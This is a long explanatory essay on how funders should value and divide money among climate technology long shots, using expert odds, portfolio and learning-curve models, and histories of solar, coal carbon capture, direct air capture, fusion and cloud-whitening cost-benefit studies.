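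In a Harvard study of solar panels, individual experts' answers implied that costs would fall by anywhere from 0.1% to 4.7% a year between 2010 and 2030, or by 2% to 62% over the two decades. Over past 20-year periods, the rate had ranged only from 2.7% to 4.6% a year. The width of the experts' ranges did not seem to depend on how much research they were asked to assume.

Researchers disagree about what to do when experts give conflicting answers. Averaging is the simplest method, but it can hide the experts' disagreement. If one expert gives the invented programme a 9% chance and another gives it 1%, the average is 5% and the programme looks worthwhile, although the second expert thinks it wastes money. Some researchers instead run the calculation separately for an optimist, a pessimist and someone in between.

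Experts also tend to anchor on the first number they hear, give too much weight to examples that come easily to mind, and state ranges that are too narrow. Some may promote the technology they work on. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible bias toward pessimism, because specialists know every obstacle in their field and people in general are bad at imagining how many small improvements add up.

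The evidence so far fits that idea for some technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared earlier forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The real cost fell within the ranges from simple statistical models more often than within the experts' ranges, and the experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower. Both methods were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the work. Expert forecasts can also change quickly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in 2020 expected future wind costs to be 50% lower than experts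 had predicted five years earlier.

Raising every expert's odds in response would be a mistake. Meng and colleagues could compare only a few related technologies, over ten years at most, and researchers can only check forecasts for technologies that companies went on to build. Trancik and colleagues note that forecasters have been too pessimistic about renewable energy but too optimistic about nuclear power and about burning plant material for energy and storing the carbon. Fusion and direct air capture plants are large and complex, so they may have more in common with nuclear power than with solar panels. Fusion, direct air capture and solar geoengineering have no categories of their own among the 31 studies, which mostly cover electricity generation.

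When experts can estimate the parts of a technology but not the whole, an analyst can combine their estimates by computer. *Too cheap to meter* (2026) does this for fusion power using Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a construction cost, a fuel cost, a building time, a discount rate and other values at random from ranges based on the published literature, then calculates the cost of electricity. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible costs. Many of the inputs can only be design estimates because no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. The results also assume a working plant, so the chance that anyone gets one working has to be estimated separately.

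### From one bet to twenty

A funder who doubts any single bet can make several. Consider twenty bets that each have a 5% chance of success. If they are independent, meaning the result of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is about 64%.

Climate bets are often correlated because they depend on the same condition. Suppose all twenty are carbon removal projects that can succeed only if some government pays for removal, and the chance of that is 40%. If a government pays, each project has a 12.5% chance of success, so each still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success is now 40% × (1 – 0.875²⁰), or 37%.

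| Number of 5% bets | Chance of at least one success, independent bets | Chance of at least one success, all needing a paying government |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 37% |
| 40 | 87% | 40% |

Correlation between the bets has little effect with five bets but a large effect with forty. Every removal project depends on a government paying for removal, which has a 40% chance, so adding projects can't raise the chance of at least one success above 40%. Going from twenty projects to forty adds less than three percentage points. If the funder could instead raise the chance that a government pays to 50%, for example by helping to set up a market for removal, the original twenty would have a 47% chance of at least one success.

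Funding different kinds of projects also helps. Suppose ten of the twenty are removal projects and the other ten are geothermal or fusion projects that would sell electricity whether or not a government pays for removal. If each still has a 5% chance of success, and the energy projects are independent of one another and of the removal projects, the chance of at least one success is 58%. The true figure would be somewhat lower because energy projects also share risks, such as cheap gas.

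According to Axios' *Y Combinator's carbon-removal push*, when Y Combinator called for carbon removal ideas in 2018, Sam Altman guessed that funding between 5 and 20 companies would give a "reasonable chance of success", though he admitted the odds were low. If "reasonable" means a 50% chance that at least one company succeeds, and the bets are independent, each company needs a 13% chance if there are five of them and a 3.4% chance if there are twenty. Funding twenty companies is therefore consistent with long odds, but funding five requires companies that are hardly long shots.

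The chances of success of Y Combinator's four ideas are probably not independent, because all four depended on somebody wanting to remove carbon dioxide. Two of them, altered ocean plankton and flooded deserts, also relied on growing plankton to absorb it, so a biological problem could make both fail. Selling hydrogen might have covered part of the cost of speeding up the way rocks absorb carbon dioxide, and selling fresh water might have covered part of the cost of flooding deserts. Altman also said that no private company should decide what to deploy and that a global debate should come first, so all four would need public consent. The twenty stakes would still have been cheap at the start, because Y Combinator initially paid $150,000 for 7% of each company, or $3 million for twenty.

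A second success may be worth much less than the first, so counting successes is not enough to value the set. If the world wants 1 GtCO2 of removal a year and one technology can supply it, the others add only a little competition. Adding up the separate values of twenty 5% bets gives the value of one full success on average. If only the first success counts, the set is worth 0.64 of a success when the bets are independent and 0.37 when they all need the same government to pay, so adding up the separate values overstates the second set's value by a factor of 2.7. Technologies can also raise each other's value, as when better batteries make solar power more useful. The National Research Council found that a rival's success or failure could change a project's value significantly, and that it still had no full method for valuing a set of projects together.

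Researchers have tried to solve this by putting experts' answers into models of the whole energy system. In one study reviewed by Anadón and colleagues, every set of research projects saved between a hundred and a thousand times its cost by making emissions cuts cheaper. Savings that large seem to justify a much larger research budget, but none of the elicitations included a question about what would happen if companies spent more or less on their own research. The models therefore can't show how much of these savings would have come from companies' research anyway. Most studies also found that the best portfolio leaves some projects out. When researchers put answers from three groups of experts into the same model, the best portfolio was different for each group.

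### When to concentrate

Twenty bets of 5% each are better than one only if every project keeps its 5% chance when the funder divides the money. A laboratory experiment may manage on a twentieth of the budget, but a demonstration plant can't be built for that amount. Anadón and colleagues found that tighter budgets led to less varied portfolios in the studies they reviewed, with some technologies getting nothing. They suggest that solar research often filled the gaps because it can be productive even at laboratory scale, unlike research on nuclear power or carbon capture.

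A further reason to concentrate appears once companies start building a technology. For many products, the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This relationship, the experience curve or Wright's law, takes its second name from Theodore Wright, who described it for aeroplanes in 1936. As a formula,

new cost = old cost × (old total production ÷ new total production)^α

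where α sets how fast costs fall. The fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 – 2^(–α). Most studies find rates between 5% and 40%, while fossil fuels and minerals show almost no long-run fall.

Small differences in the learning rate greatly change how much production must grow to reach a given cost. Suppose direct air capture costs $400 a tonne and would find buyers at $100. Total production would have to grow about 74-fold to reach that price with a learning rate of 20%, and about 9,000-fold with a rate of 10%.

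*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Harry Markowitz's standard theory of financial investment. Buying a share doesn't make the company better, so investors can reduce risk by spreading their money, with little downside. But producing more of a technology makes it cheaper, so spreading production slows the fall in each technology's cost. In the paper's main example, two technologies have each produced one unit, buyers want two more units in total, and α is 0.5, a learning rate of 29%. Leaving chance aside, if both units come from one technology, its cost falls to 58% of its starting level. If one comes from each, both costs fall only to 71%.

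Uncertainty is a reason to spread production across technologies, because any one technology's cost can jump or stall unexpectedly. Way and colleagues look for the mix of production with the lowest expected cost plus a penalty for uncertainty. The best choice is to put everything into one technology when the penalty is small and to spread production when it is large. In between, two very different mixes can be almost equally good, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch the best choice from one to the other. In one case, the second technology's learning rate was about 38%, give or take one percentage point. The best split was roughly 80 to 20, but that uncertainty was enough to reverse which technology should get the 80.

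The case for concentrating production on one technology is stronger when the same shocks hit both. Spreading production then gives less protection, and Way and colleagues find that the best mix becomes more lopsided. For example, dividing production among twenty removal projects that all depend on the same government to pay gives little protection if that government refuses, and none of them gets cheap quickly.

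Concentrating works only if the market is big enough. Way and colleagues also model a cheap, mature technology facing a new one that costs twice as much but whose cost falls slightly faster as production grows. Demand has to reach at least 20 times the new technology's past production before any of it is worth building. When risk aversion is low, the best choice also depends on the discount rate. At a very low rate, it is best to build the new technology from the start and benefit later, while at the model's middle rate it is best to stay with the old one throughout. If each period lasts 35 years, those rates are about 0.3% and 3% a year, so the rate in the invented programme would favour the old technology in this example. The model has only two technologies and two periods, and its parameters are illustrative, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the thresholds.

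A technology's future cost depends on how much the lessons from one design carry over to others, as well as on the learning rate. Suppose companies build eight plants of eight different designs. If all the lessons carry over, the number of plants has doubled three times since the first, and at a learning rate of 20% the cost has nearly halved. If none do, each design is still at its first plant and its cost has not fallen. *The structure of technological learning* finds this kind of uncertainty in equipment for making hydrogen from water, where reasonable models give very different future costs at the same learning rate.

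Most long shots have no production record, so they have no learning curve. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a way around this that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. Experts are poor at predicting the cost of a new technology but better at judging how complex its design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Sievert and colleagues therefore asked experts for those judgments and matched them to the learning rates of existing technologies of similar complexity. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The method can't show whether a technology will work, but it can help estimate how quickly its cost would fall if it did.

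The case for spreading money across many designs therefore weakens as a technology matures. Before anyone has a working version, there is no production to learn from, and more attempts raise the chance of finding something that works, as long as each gets enough money to be a real test. After that, it makes sense to put more money into fewer designs. Where experts can't give meaningful odds, Trancik and colleagues recommend spreading money across the full set of energy technologies until there is better information.

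They also describe a method for funders whose experts disagree. It compares possible portfolios under every plausible set of odds and drops any portfolio that does worse than another under all of them. Technologies that appear in every remaining portfolio are good candidates for early funding, whichever expert turns out to be right. In the invented programme, the method would rule out spending the $1 billion at once, because starting with the pilot does better whether the chance of success is 5% or 1%.

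## Check the estimates against past long shots

Expert odds and cost forecasts are guesses, but some are old enough to check. Solar panels, carbon capture at coal plants, direct air capture and fusion have all received public money based on promises to deliver by a certain date. Solar delivered what was promised about 25 years late. Most of the coal carbon capture projects never opened. Direct air capture and fusion are behind schedule, and it is too early to say whether either will fail.

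### Solar panels

Electricity from solar panels cost about $300,000 per megawatt-hour in 1957 and has since fallen to as little as $17 in the sunniest places, according to *How solar energy became cheap*, Hacker's summary of a history by the energy researcher Gregory Nemet. That is an average fall of 14% a year for about 65 years. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How to Foster a Direct Air Capture Cost ‘Miracle’*, published in October 2026, puts the fall over the past 20 years at more than 90%. The panels alone cost about $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, in 2019 dollars.

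The first official target for solar panel prices was far too optimistic. In 1975 the US government started a programme that aimed to cut the price to 50 cents a watt within about ten years. In the mid-1980s panels still cost several dollars a watt, and manufacturers didn't reach the inflation-adjusted target until around 2010.

By then other countries had done much of the work of developing solar panels and creating a market for them. American laboratories and the space programme had produced the first useful panels, and federal spending on solar research peaked at around $150 million a year in about 1980, before the Reagan administration cut it sharply. Japan subsidised panels on household roofs from 1994 and lowered the subsidy as prices fell. In 2000 Germany required grid companies to buy solar power at a high fixed price for 20 years, which committed its electricity customers to paying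 roughly €200 billion in all. Chinese companies built very large factories to meet that demand.

Barrett cites an estimate that gives research most of the credit for cheaper panels. That share isn't the return on research grants alone, so it doesn't show that grants work better than subsidising demand. Most of the public money went into demand, and those subsidies worked partly by causing research and mass production. Companies paid for much of the research themselves because they expected to sell more panels, and they wouldn't have built giant factories without customers.

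### Carbon capture at coal plants

Starting in 2009, the US Department of Energy tried to show that carbon capture could work at commercial scale, choosing eight projects at coal plants and three at industrial sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed their outcomes in *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021), the source of the figures below.

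| | Coal plants | Industrial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 8 | 3 |
| Projects built and run | 1 | 2 |
| Average planned budget | over $1.4bn | about $360m |
| Federal money spent | $684m | $438m |
| Federal money spent on projects nobody built | $489m | $13m |

The one coal project, Petra Nova in Texas, cost the government $195 million. Its owners planned to capture at least 90% of the carbon dioxide in part of a power station's exhaust, up to 1.4 million tonnes a year, and pipe it about 80 miles to an oil field to push out more oil. The project started up in late 2016. In May 2020 the owners reportedly stopped it because oil had become too cheap, and it did not run again until 2023.

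Department officials and company representatives told GAO that the projects had stopped for economic reasons and that the technical problems had solutions. Shale gas had made coal power uncompetitive even without capture equipment. Companies had also expected Congress to create a carbon market, but the 2009 bill that passed the House never reached a vote in the Senate. American Electric Power left the programme for that reason. Basin Electric found it had no workable business plan even with $100 million of federal money on offer.

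The outcome fits the National Research Council panel's finding that this research is worthwhile only if governments limit emissions. In the expected-value formula, the department raised the chance that the technology would work, but the chance that anyone would need it fell sharply.

Larger projects were also less likely to open. None of the five with budgets above $500 million did, because few investors wanted to lend that much to something so risky. The pattern holds beyond the United States. Nemet and two colleagues examined 263 capture projects from 1995 to 2018 and found that sponsors had cancelled or shelved about 43% of them, including nearly 80% of the large ones.

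The department could have lost much less. It had divided each project into stages with spending limits, much like the pilot in the invented $1 billion programme. At the industrial sites it used the stages properly, paying 13 projects for early design work and then choosing three. At the coal plants it wanted to spend economic stimulus money quickly, so it negotiated in under three months instead of up to a year and committed itself fully at the start. When four coal projects missed their milestones, senior officials overrode the spending limits. The department spent $472 million on planning and designing those four, almost $300 million more than it had intended, before cancelling them all.

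Companies worldwide had permanently stored 383 million tonnes of captured carbon dioxide by 2024, according to an audit led by Imperial College London and described by Nelder (2026) in *NN#4*. Nelder, a critic of the technology, notes that this 28-year total equals about 1% of one year's energy emissions. Capture plants can now handle around 50 million tonnes a year, but most serve gas processing and other industry, and only a handful are at power stations.

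### Direct air capture since the $94 estimate

In June 2018, engineers at Carbon Engineering, a Canadian company, published a design for a plant that would capture a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air for $94 to $232 a tonne. Many people remembered only the lower number. The estimate excluded the cost of storing the gas, and nobody had built the plant.

Buyers have paid far more. *Voluntary demand for CDR* (carbon dioxide removal), by Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), gives the average contract price for air capture with storage as $315 a tonne in 2024, more than three times $94, and $593 in 2025. The rise doesn't prove that costs went up, since few buyers disclose their prices and a price can include a profit or hide a subsidy.

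Delivery is the bigger disappointment. The table adds up two years of their data for some newer removal methods. Each credit stands for one tonne and is issued once someone has verified the removal. The last column shows how much of this market has been promised but not yet delivered. It is not a failure rate, because many contracts run for years.

| Method | Average price, 2025 | Tonnes contracted, 2024–25 | Credits issued, 2024–25 | Issued as share of contracted |
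|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning plants for energy and storing the carbon | $364 | 25.9 million | 521,000 | 2% |
| Biochar (charcoal added to soil) | $136 | 4.1 million | 1.18 million | 29% |
| Direct air capture with storage | $593 | 1.1 million | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| Spreading crushed rock on land | $407 | 563,000 | 21,000 | 4% |
| Making seawater more alkaline | $279 | 257,000 | 3,300 | 1% |

Mammoth, the largest air capture plant in operation, can in principle remove 36,000 tonnes a year, but all the air capture projects in this data together received 848 credits in 2025. Climeworks opened the plant in Iceland in 2024 and designed it for 72 collector containers. According to Jendrischik (2026), in *Climeworks Mammoth*, two of them were running as planned by September 2026 and the company had halved its costs.

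The 2018 design is about to get its first large test. Occidental Petroleum, which bought Carbon Engineering, has been building a plant called Stratos in West Texas since May 2023 to capture up to 500,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Occidental first planned to start the plant in late 2024 and now says it will start at the end of 2026. The company has put the cost at about $1.3 billion. The 2018 study estimated about $1.1 billion for a first plant twice the size, so each tonne of yearly capacity has cost more than double the estimate.

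Forecasts have become more modest as a result. In *The cost of direct air capture and storage can be reduced*, Young, McQueen and colleagues (2023) expect costs to fall to $100–600 a tonne and think they are unlikely to drop below the industry's stated targets. Climeworks' co-chief executive said in 2023 that the company's prices could still be as high as $300 a tonne in 2050, according to the Penn Center for Science, Sustainability, and the Media (2023).

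*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer removal methods took about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air in 2025, a total that has been growing by 40% a year. Solar power grew about that fast. But the most ambitious scenarios for 1.5°C require 70 million tonnes a year by 2030, so removal would have to double every year. Companies have announced 42 million tonnes of capacity for 2030, but existing plants and those under construction add up to 8.4 million, and in recent years companies have built only 20% of what they planned.

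### A market with one main customer

The removal market has depended on one buyer, Microsoft, much as the hypothetical set of twenty projects depended on one government. Johnstone and colleagues found that Microsoft bought 82% of the tonnes contracted from newer methods in 2024 and 2025.

In April 2026, news reports said that Microsoft was pausing its purchases of carbon removal. *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that the company has told some suppliers about the pause and says it may already have bought enough to meet its target. But in June it agreed to buy almost 37,000 tonnes from the Indian company Alt Carbon, according to Servan's *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (2026). That is about a thousandth of the 37 million tonnes it had bought before.

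Purchases by other buyers are growing from a small base. Rink (2026) calculates in *Durable CDR Market Update* that purchases grew by 151% a year from 2021 to 2025 among buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier, a group of companies that commits in advance to buying removal. These smaller buyers signed for only 17% of the tonnes but received 90% of those delivered, so Microsoft's pause threatens future plants more than present deliveries. Frontier added $915 million to its fund in June 2026, bringing the total above $1.8 billion. In October it agreed to pay the Omani company 44.01 $11.7 million, or about $559 a tonne, to store 20,932 tonnes underground as rock (Gulam, 2026, *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*).

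Only governments could easily replace a customer of Microsoft's size. The EU plans to buy 250 million tonnes of removal (Jendrischik, 2026, *Kosten der CO2-Entnahme*). Companies had bought about 49 million credits by June for around $12 billion, an average of $245 each. At that price, the EU's purchase would cost about $61 billion. US support has been less steady. Congress set aside $3.5 billion for regional air capture hubs in 2021, but the money came into doubt under the next administration before the government restored it.

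### What became of Y Combinator's four ideas

In 2018, Y Combinator asked for start-ups to work on four ideas for carbon removal. Sam Altman told Greentech Media, "These are all unlikely to work," but he hoped to fund five start-ups within a year. Eight years later, one of the four ideas has reached the market in some form.

That idea was to use electricity to speed up the reaction between carbon dioxide and common rocks, which turns the gas into dissolved minerals. Its closest successors are companies that make seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Greg Rau, a scientist who had worked on the electrical method for years, co-founded one of them, Planetary, in Canada. The average price of such removal fell from $451 a tonne in 2024 to $279 in 2025, when the first 3,300 credits appeared. The business is real but very small, and measuring how much carbon the sea has taken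 up is still difficult.

The other three ideas have no place among the ten newer methods that Johnstone and colleagues track:

- **Engineered plankton** would have locked carbon into a stable material. The nearest thing on sale is sinking plant matter in the ocean, which uses no engineered organisms. Running Tide, an American company that pioneered it, closed in 2024.
- **Enzymes outside living cells** would have fixed carbon without the cell around them. Researchers have made such systems work in the laboratory, but at a tiny scale.
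- **Flooded deserts** would have held millions of shallow reservoirs, each a square kilometre in size, to absorb carbon. The company Brilliant Planet has tried a much smaller relative of the idea, growing algae in seawater ponds on the Moroccan coast and burying them.

Y Combinator did later back carbon companies with other ideas, including Pachama, which used satellite images to check forest credits, and Living Carbon, which engineers trees to grow faster.

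This record is weak evidence against the original call. Four independent bets, each with a 5% chance of success, will all fail 81% of the time, so a sensible funder should have expected a result at least this bad. The four attempts also cost very little. They do show how far an idea can be from a product, because three of them never reached the point where a cost estimate would mean much.

### Fusion

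At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by about 2000 and called for roughly doubling the fusion budget within seven years. Congress then let the budget shrink, so supporters of fusion can fairly say that the law's timetable was never tested with the planned funding.

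ITER, the jointly funded fusion experiment, has fallen behind schedule despite having the money. Its seven members signed the agreement in 2006 and planned to start the machine in 2016. They later moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 the managers proposed starting research in 2034 and using full fusion fuel from 2039. Estimates of construction costs have risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Even if ITER works perfectly, it will not generate electricity, so a power plant based on it would come later still.

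Fusion physicists have reached some of the goals they set, usually late. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California that cost about $3.5 billion, aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of a fuel capsule than the laser delivered to it. It did so in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy released was around 1% of the electricity used. The JET machine in England, which held hot fuel in a magnetic field, produced a record 69 megajoules over about five seconds in 2023, but heating the fuel took more energy than that.

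Private companies promise to go faster, and investors had given them about $9.8 billion by mid-2025. Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in 2018 that by 2025 its test reactor would produce more energy than it took to heat the fuel, and later moved the date to 2027. Helion said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would show a net gain of electricity in 2024, but it only began operating Polaris at the end of that year. These delays are much shorter than ITER's 18 years, but the companies are still building experimental machines.

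### What separated success from failure

The four technologies differ most in how many times people have been able to build them and in who would buy the result if governments lost interest in the climate.

| Technology | Size of one unit | Units built | Buyers who don't need a climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | a few hundred watts | billions | satellites, buoys, calculators, remote telephone relays; now most electricity users |
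| Capture at US coal plants | a project of $1.4bn on average | one of the eight projects | oil fields, when oil is expensive |
| Direct air capture | from small pilots to 500,000 tonnes a year | a few dozen, nearly all small | few so far |
| Fusion | a machine costing about $1bn or more | no power plants | electricity users, if it is cheap enough |

**Unit size and repeat production** go together. A solar manufacturer that finds a better way to cut silicon can use it on the next million panels, and a bad batch costs little. Petra Nova's engineers had no second plant where they could apply what they had learned. BloombergNEF's *Out of Thin Air* applies this reasoning to air capture. Large plants that use liquid chemicals, as Stratos will, are the cheapest to build at first because they use existing equipment, but they offer fewer chances to learn. Modular machines like Climeworks' start out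 more expensive but could get cheaper faster. CleanTechnica's *Why Direct Air Capture Won't Replicate the Solar Revolution* (2025) argues that air capture as a whole depends too much on large-scale infrastructure to follow solar's path.

Mammoth's early troubles suggest that a modular plant design can succeed only if the modules work and someone orders thousands more of them. A funder assessing such a design should ask how many units the company will have made by the time the grant runs out.

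**Buyers who did not depend on climate policy** helped solar through difficult decades. Satellites and remote relays had no cheaper source of power, so their owners paid high prices and kept manufacturers in business after the US government cut solar research funding. The industrial capture projects had a similar advantage because they were attached to plants that made hydrogen and ethanol for existing customers. Unlike the coal projects, they did not have to compete in the electricity market.

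Such buyers are useful but not dependable. Petra Nova had one in its oil field, but the project stopped when the oil price fell. Some air capture companies are now seeking oil producers as buyers too. In December 2026 the American company Spiritus announced the first use of air-captured carbon dioxide in a working US oil field, according to Pollution Online's *Spiritus Delivers First-Ever Air-Captured CO2 For Enhanced Oil Recovery*. The delivery weighed just over two kilograms. Occidental wants to offer carbon capture services to data centres and power plants, but its chief executive told investors in August that it can't keep investing in low-carbon projects without support from regulators or other companies.

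Niche buyers were also too few to make solar cheap. Most of the price drop that made it competitive with coal came after Japan and Germany began paying households and companies to install panels. van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues (2025), in *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*, conclude from more than 800 papers that air capture can grow only with long-term subsidies like those renewable energy received. Solar could do without subsidies once its price fell, but carbon removal has no customers of its own to take over the funding.

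### How far to trust the solar example

People often cite solar because it worked, and few write histories of the long shots that failed. In 1980, when American spending on solar research was at its peak, Congress also created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to turn coal and shale into oil. The corporation could eventually have received up to $88 billion, and its target was two million barrels a day by 1992. Congress closed it in 1986, after oil prices fell, and it had achieved almost nothing. An adviser in 1980 would have had no obvious way of telling which programme would succeed.

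A funder who estimates a new technology's odds from solar, wind and batteries is therefore looking only at winners. Learning rates have the same bias, because nobody has a 40-year cost record for a product that companies stopped making. The capture programme, in which one of eight coal projects and three of eleven projects overall opened, is a more sobering starting point. Engineers already knew how to build those technologies, so even these success rates are too optimistic for something like engineered plankton.

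Judging too early produces the opposite mistake. An auditor who looked at solar in 1990 would have found a missed price target, a shrunken research budget and a product that only a few specialist buyers could afford. The $94 estimate for air capture is eight years old, and solar took about 35 years to meet its target. A 35-year wait would help with a peak in warming around 2050 only if it had already begun, and a technology that is late now may never arrive.

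Solar's history also weakens the claim that research lets governments avoid the politics of cutting emissions. The German law that did much to make panels cheap was a climate policy, and every panel it funded displaced some coal or gas power. Research grants sustained the technology until there was a market, but governments had to create most of that market. If they had funded only research and waited for a breakthrough before buying clean power, they would have left out the larger and more expensive part of what made solar succeed.

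## Divide the money between long shots and emissions cuts

Solar power needed research grants first and then much more money for deployment, which means building and installing a technology that already works. Anyone dividing a climate budget has to choose how much to spend on each. Economists recommend moving money from one to the other until the next dollar would do the same expected good in both. The good done by that next dollar, called its marginal benefit, can differ greatly from the average benefit of the dollars already spent, and confusing the two can badly misdirect a budget.

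### Compare the next dollar

Suppose a funder has $6 billion to divide between long-shot research and emissions cuts. The table uses invented figures for the expected benefit of each extra billion.

| Billion spent | Benefit if it goes to long-shot research | Benefit if it goes to emissions cuts |
|---|---|---|
| First | $7.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Second | $4.0bn | $2.9bn |
| Third | $2.5bn | $2.8bn |
| Fourth | $1.0bn | $2.7bn |
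| Fifth | $0.5bn | $2.6bn |
| Sixth | $0.2bn | $2.5bn |

The benefit of each extra dollar spent on long-shot research falls quickly, because the funder pays for the best projects first and the number of good teams and ideas is limited. It falls more slowly for emissions cuts, since a country that has replaced one coal plant usually has another to replace at a similar cost.

The best split is $2 billion for research and $4 billion for cuts, which brings $22.4 billion of benefit. Spending everything on cuts brings $16.5 billion, and spending everything on research brings $15.2 billion. At the best split, moving another $1 billion from cuts to research would add $2.5 billion of benefit from research but lose $2.7 billion from cuts, even though research returns an average of $5.50 per dollar and cuts return $2.85.

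The right share also depends on the size of the budget. A funder with $2 billion should put all of it into research. One with $60 billion might give research $3 billion, because nearly all the rest would do more good if spent on emissions cuts. The amounts in the table must include spending by all funders, though. If governments have already paid for the first $2 billion of research, a small foundation's research spending starts in the third billion.

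The rule doesn't always lead to funding both. A long shot with almost no chance of success may get nothing, because even the first dollar spent on it does less good than the last dollar spent on emissions cuts. Long shots and emissions cuts can also affect each other. For example, a carbon price can create customers for a new technology.

The world already spends in roughly this pattern, putting far more into building clean energy than into energy research. That doesn't prove the balance is right, because nobody has measured the actual returns on each kind of spending.

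### Five economists and $250 billion a year

In 2009 Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist known for criticising climate policy, had his think tank, the Copenhagen Consensus Center, ask five economists which solutions would do the most good if the world spent up to $250 billion a year on climate change for ten years. The economists were Jagdish Bhagwati, Finn Kydland, Thomas Schelling, Vernon Smith and Nancy Stokey, three of whom had won the Nobel prize. Each ranked the proposals, and *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* reports the median rankings.

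| Rating | Options, best first |
|---|---|
| Very good | 1. Research on marine cloud whitening; 2. Energy research; 3. Research on stratospheric aerosols; 4. Research on carbon storage |
| Good | 5. Planning for adaptation; 6. Research on air capture |
| Fair | 7. Technology transfers; 8. Forests; 9. Cleaner stoves in developing countries |
| Poor | 10. Methane cuts; 11. Cleaner diesel vehicles; 12. A $20 carbon tax in rich countries |
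| Very poor | 13. A $0.50 global carbon tax; 14. A $3 global carbon tax; 15. A $68 global carbon tax |

The better-known form of solar geoengineering would put fine particles, called stratospheric aerosols, in the upper atmosphere. In marine cloud brightening, ships would spray seawater droplets into low clouds to make them whiter.

The six options rated good or better would cost about $110 billion a year, leaving $140 billion unspent. Almost none of the $110 billion was for the top-ranked option. In *An Analysis of Climate Engineering as a Response to Climate Change*, the main geoengineering paper the panel read, Bickel and Lane asked for $750 million a year, or 0.3% of the ceiling, for research on both solar geoengineering and air capture. Energy research probably accounted for most of the $110 billion, since Lomborg wanted to invest about $100 billion a year in it.

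A ranking therefore doesn't show how to divide the money. A funder could learn from the top ranking that research on cloud whitening was a good buy at $750 million, but not whether it would still be one at $7 billion. The economists' document recommends "Marine Cloud Whitening Research", but the results page of the Copenhagen Consensus Center lists only "Marine Cloud Whitening", as if the panel had endorsed the whitening itself.

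### How cloud whitening got a ratio of 7,000 to 1

Bickel and Lane used DICE, a computer model of the world economy and climate that the economist William Nordhaus developed. Their calculation had four steps:

1. They ran the model without geoengineering, but with the emissions cuts it treats as best. Over 200 years, climate damage and the cost of the cuts came to $18.2 trillion in present value.
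2. They ran it again with enough cloud whitening from 2025 to cancel 1 watt of warming per square metre, about 0.3% of incoming sunlight. The total fell to $11.9 trillion, a benefit of $6.3 trillion.
3. They estimated that this would take fewer than 300 unmanned ships at $3 million each, replaced every ten years. The present value of that cost is $0.9 billion.
4. Dividing the benefit by the cost gave a ratio of about 7,000 to 1.

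The ratio compares the benefits and costs of deployment and leaves out the research programme that the panel ranked first. Bickel and Lane assumed that governments would eventually use the technology if research confirmed large benefits. They also wrote that it was not ready for deployment and that only research could resolve the questions about its side effects.

Research should get credit for only part of the benefits of deployment, but this correction alone would not have been enough to reject the proposal. Ten years of research at $750 million a year would cost $7.5 billion. If deployment really were worth $6.3 trillion, the research would pay for itself with about a 1 in 800 chance of leading to deployment.

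The more serious gap is that Bickel and Lane counted the cost of the ships but not the cost of any harm. They noted that losing a tenth of India's monsoon-dependent output could cost $4.5–9 billion a year. They meant this only as an illustration, and thought cloud whitening might avoid the problem because ships can stay away from seas upwind of dry land. But if the loss occurred every year, it would cost $45–90 billion a decade, compared with under $1 billion for the ships, and the benefit-cost ratio would fall from about 7,000 to around 70–130, which is still very high. The harm would have to reach roughly $6 trillion to turn the gain into a loss, and nobody had estimated the harm in money.

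The climate scientist Alan Robock made the same complaint on the blog RealClimate, arguing that the paper left out the costs of many possible harms. Anne Smith tried to fix this in *A Perspective Paper on Climate Engineering as a Response to Climate Change* (2009), one of the reviews that Lomborg's think tank commissioned. She added unintended consequences and calculated the value of information, which is how much a decision improves when research comes first.

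Suppose, using invented figures, that deployment has an even chance of bringing $6 trillion of net benefit and an even chance of doing $8 trillion of net harm. On average it loses $1 trillion, so a careful government would not try it. If research could reliably tell the two cases apart, governments could deploy only in the good one, for an expected gain of $3 trillion. The research is worth nothing if governments would refuse to deploy regardless of the findings, and it can do damage if they deploy because it wrongly found deployment safe. Bickel and Lane accepted that someone should do this kind of analysis, but said it needed assumptions they could not yet support.

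Benefit-cost ratios are also a poor way to choose between projects of different sizes. When Bickel and Lane delayed the start of cloud whitening from 2025 to 2055, the benefit fell from $6.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion, but the ratio doubled to about 14,500 because the cost fell by a larger proportion. They also found diminishing returns, with the first watt per square metre worth $6.3 trillion, the second $4.7 trillion and the third $3.0 trillion.

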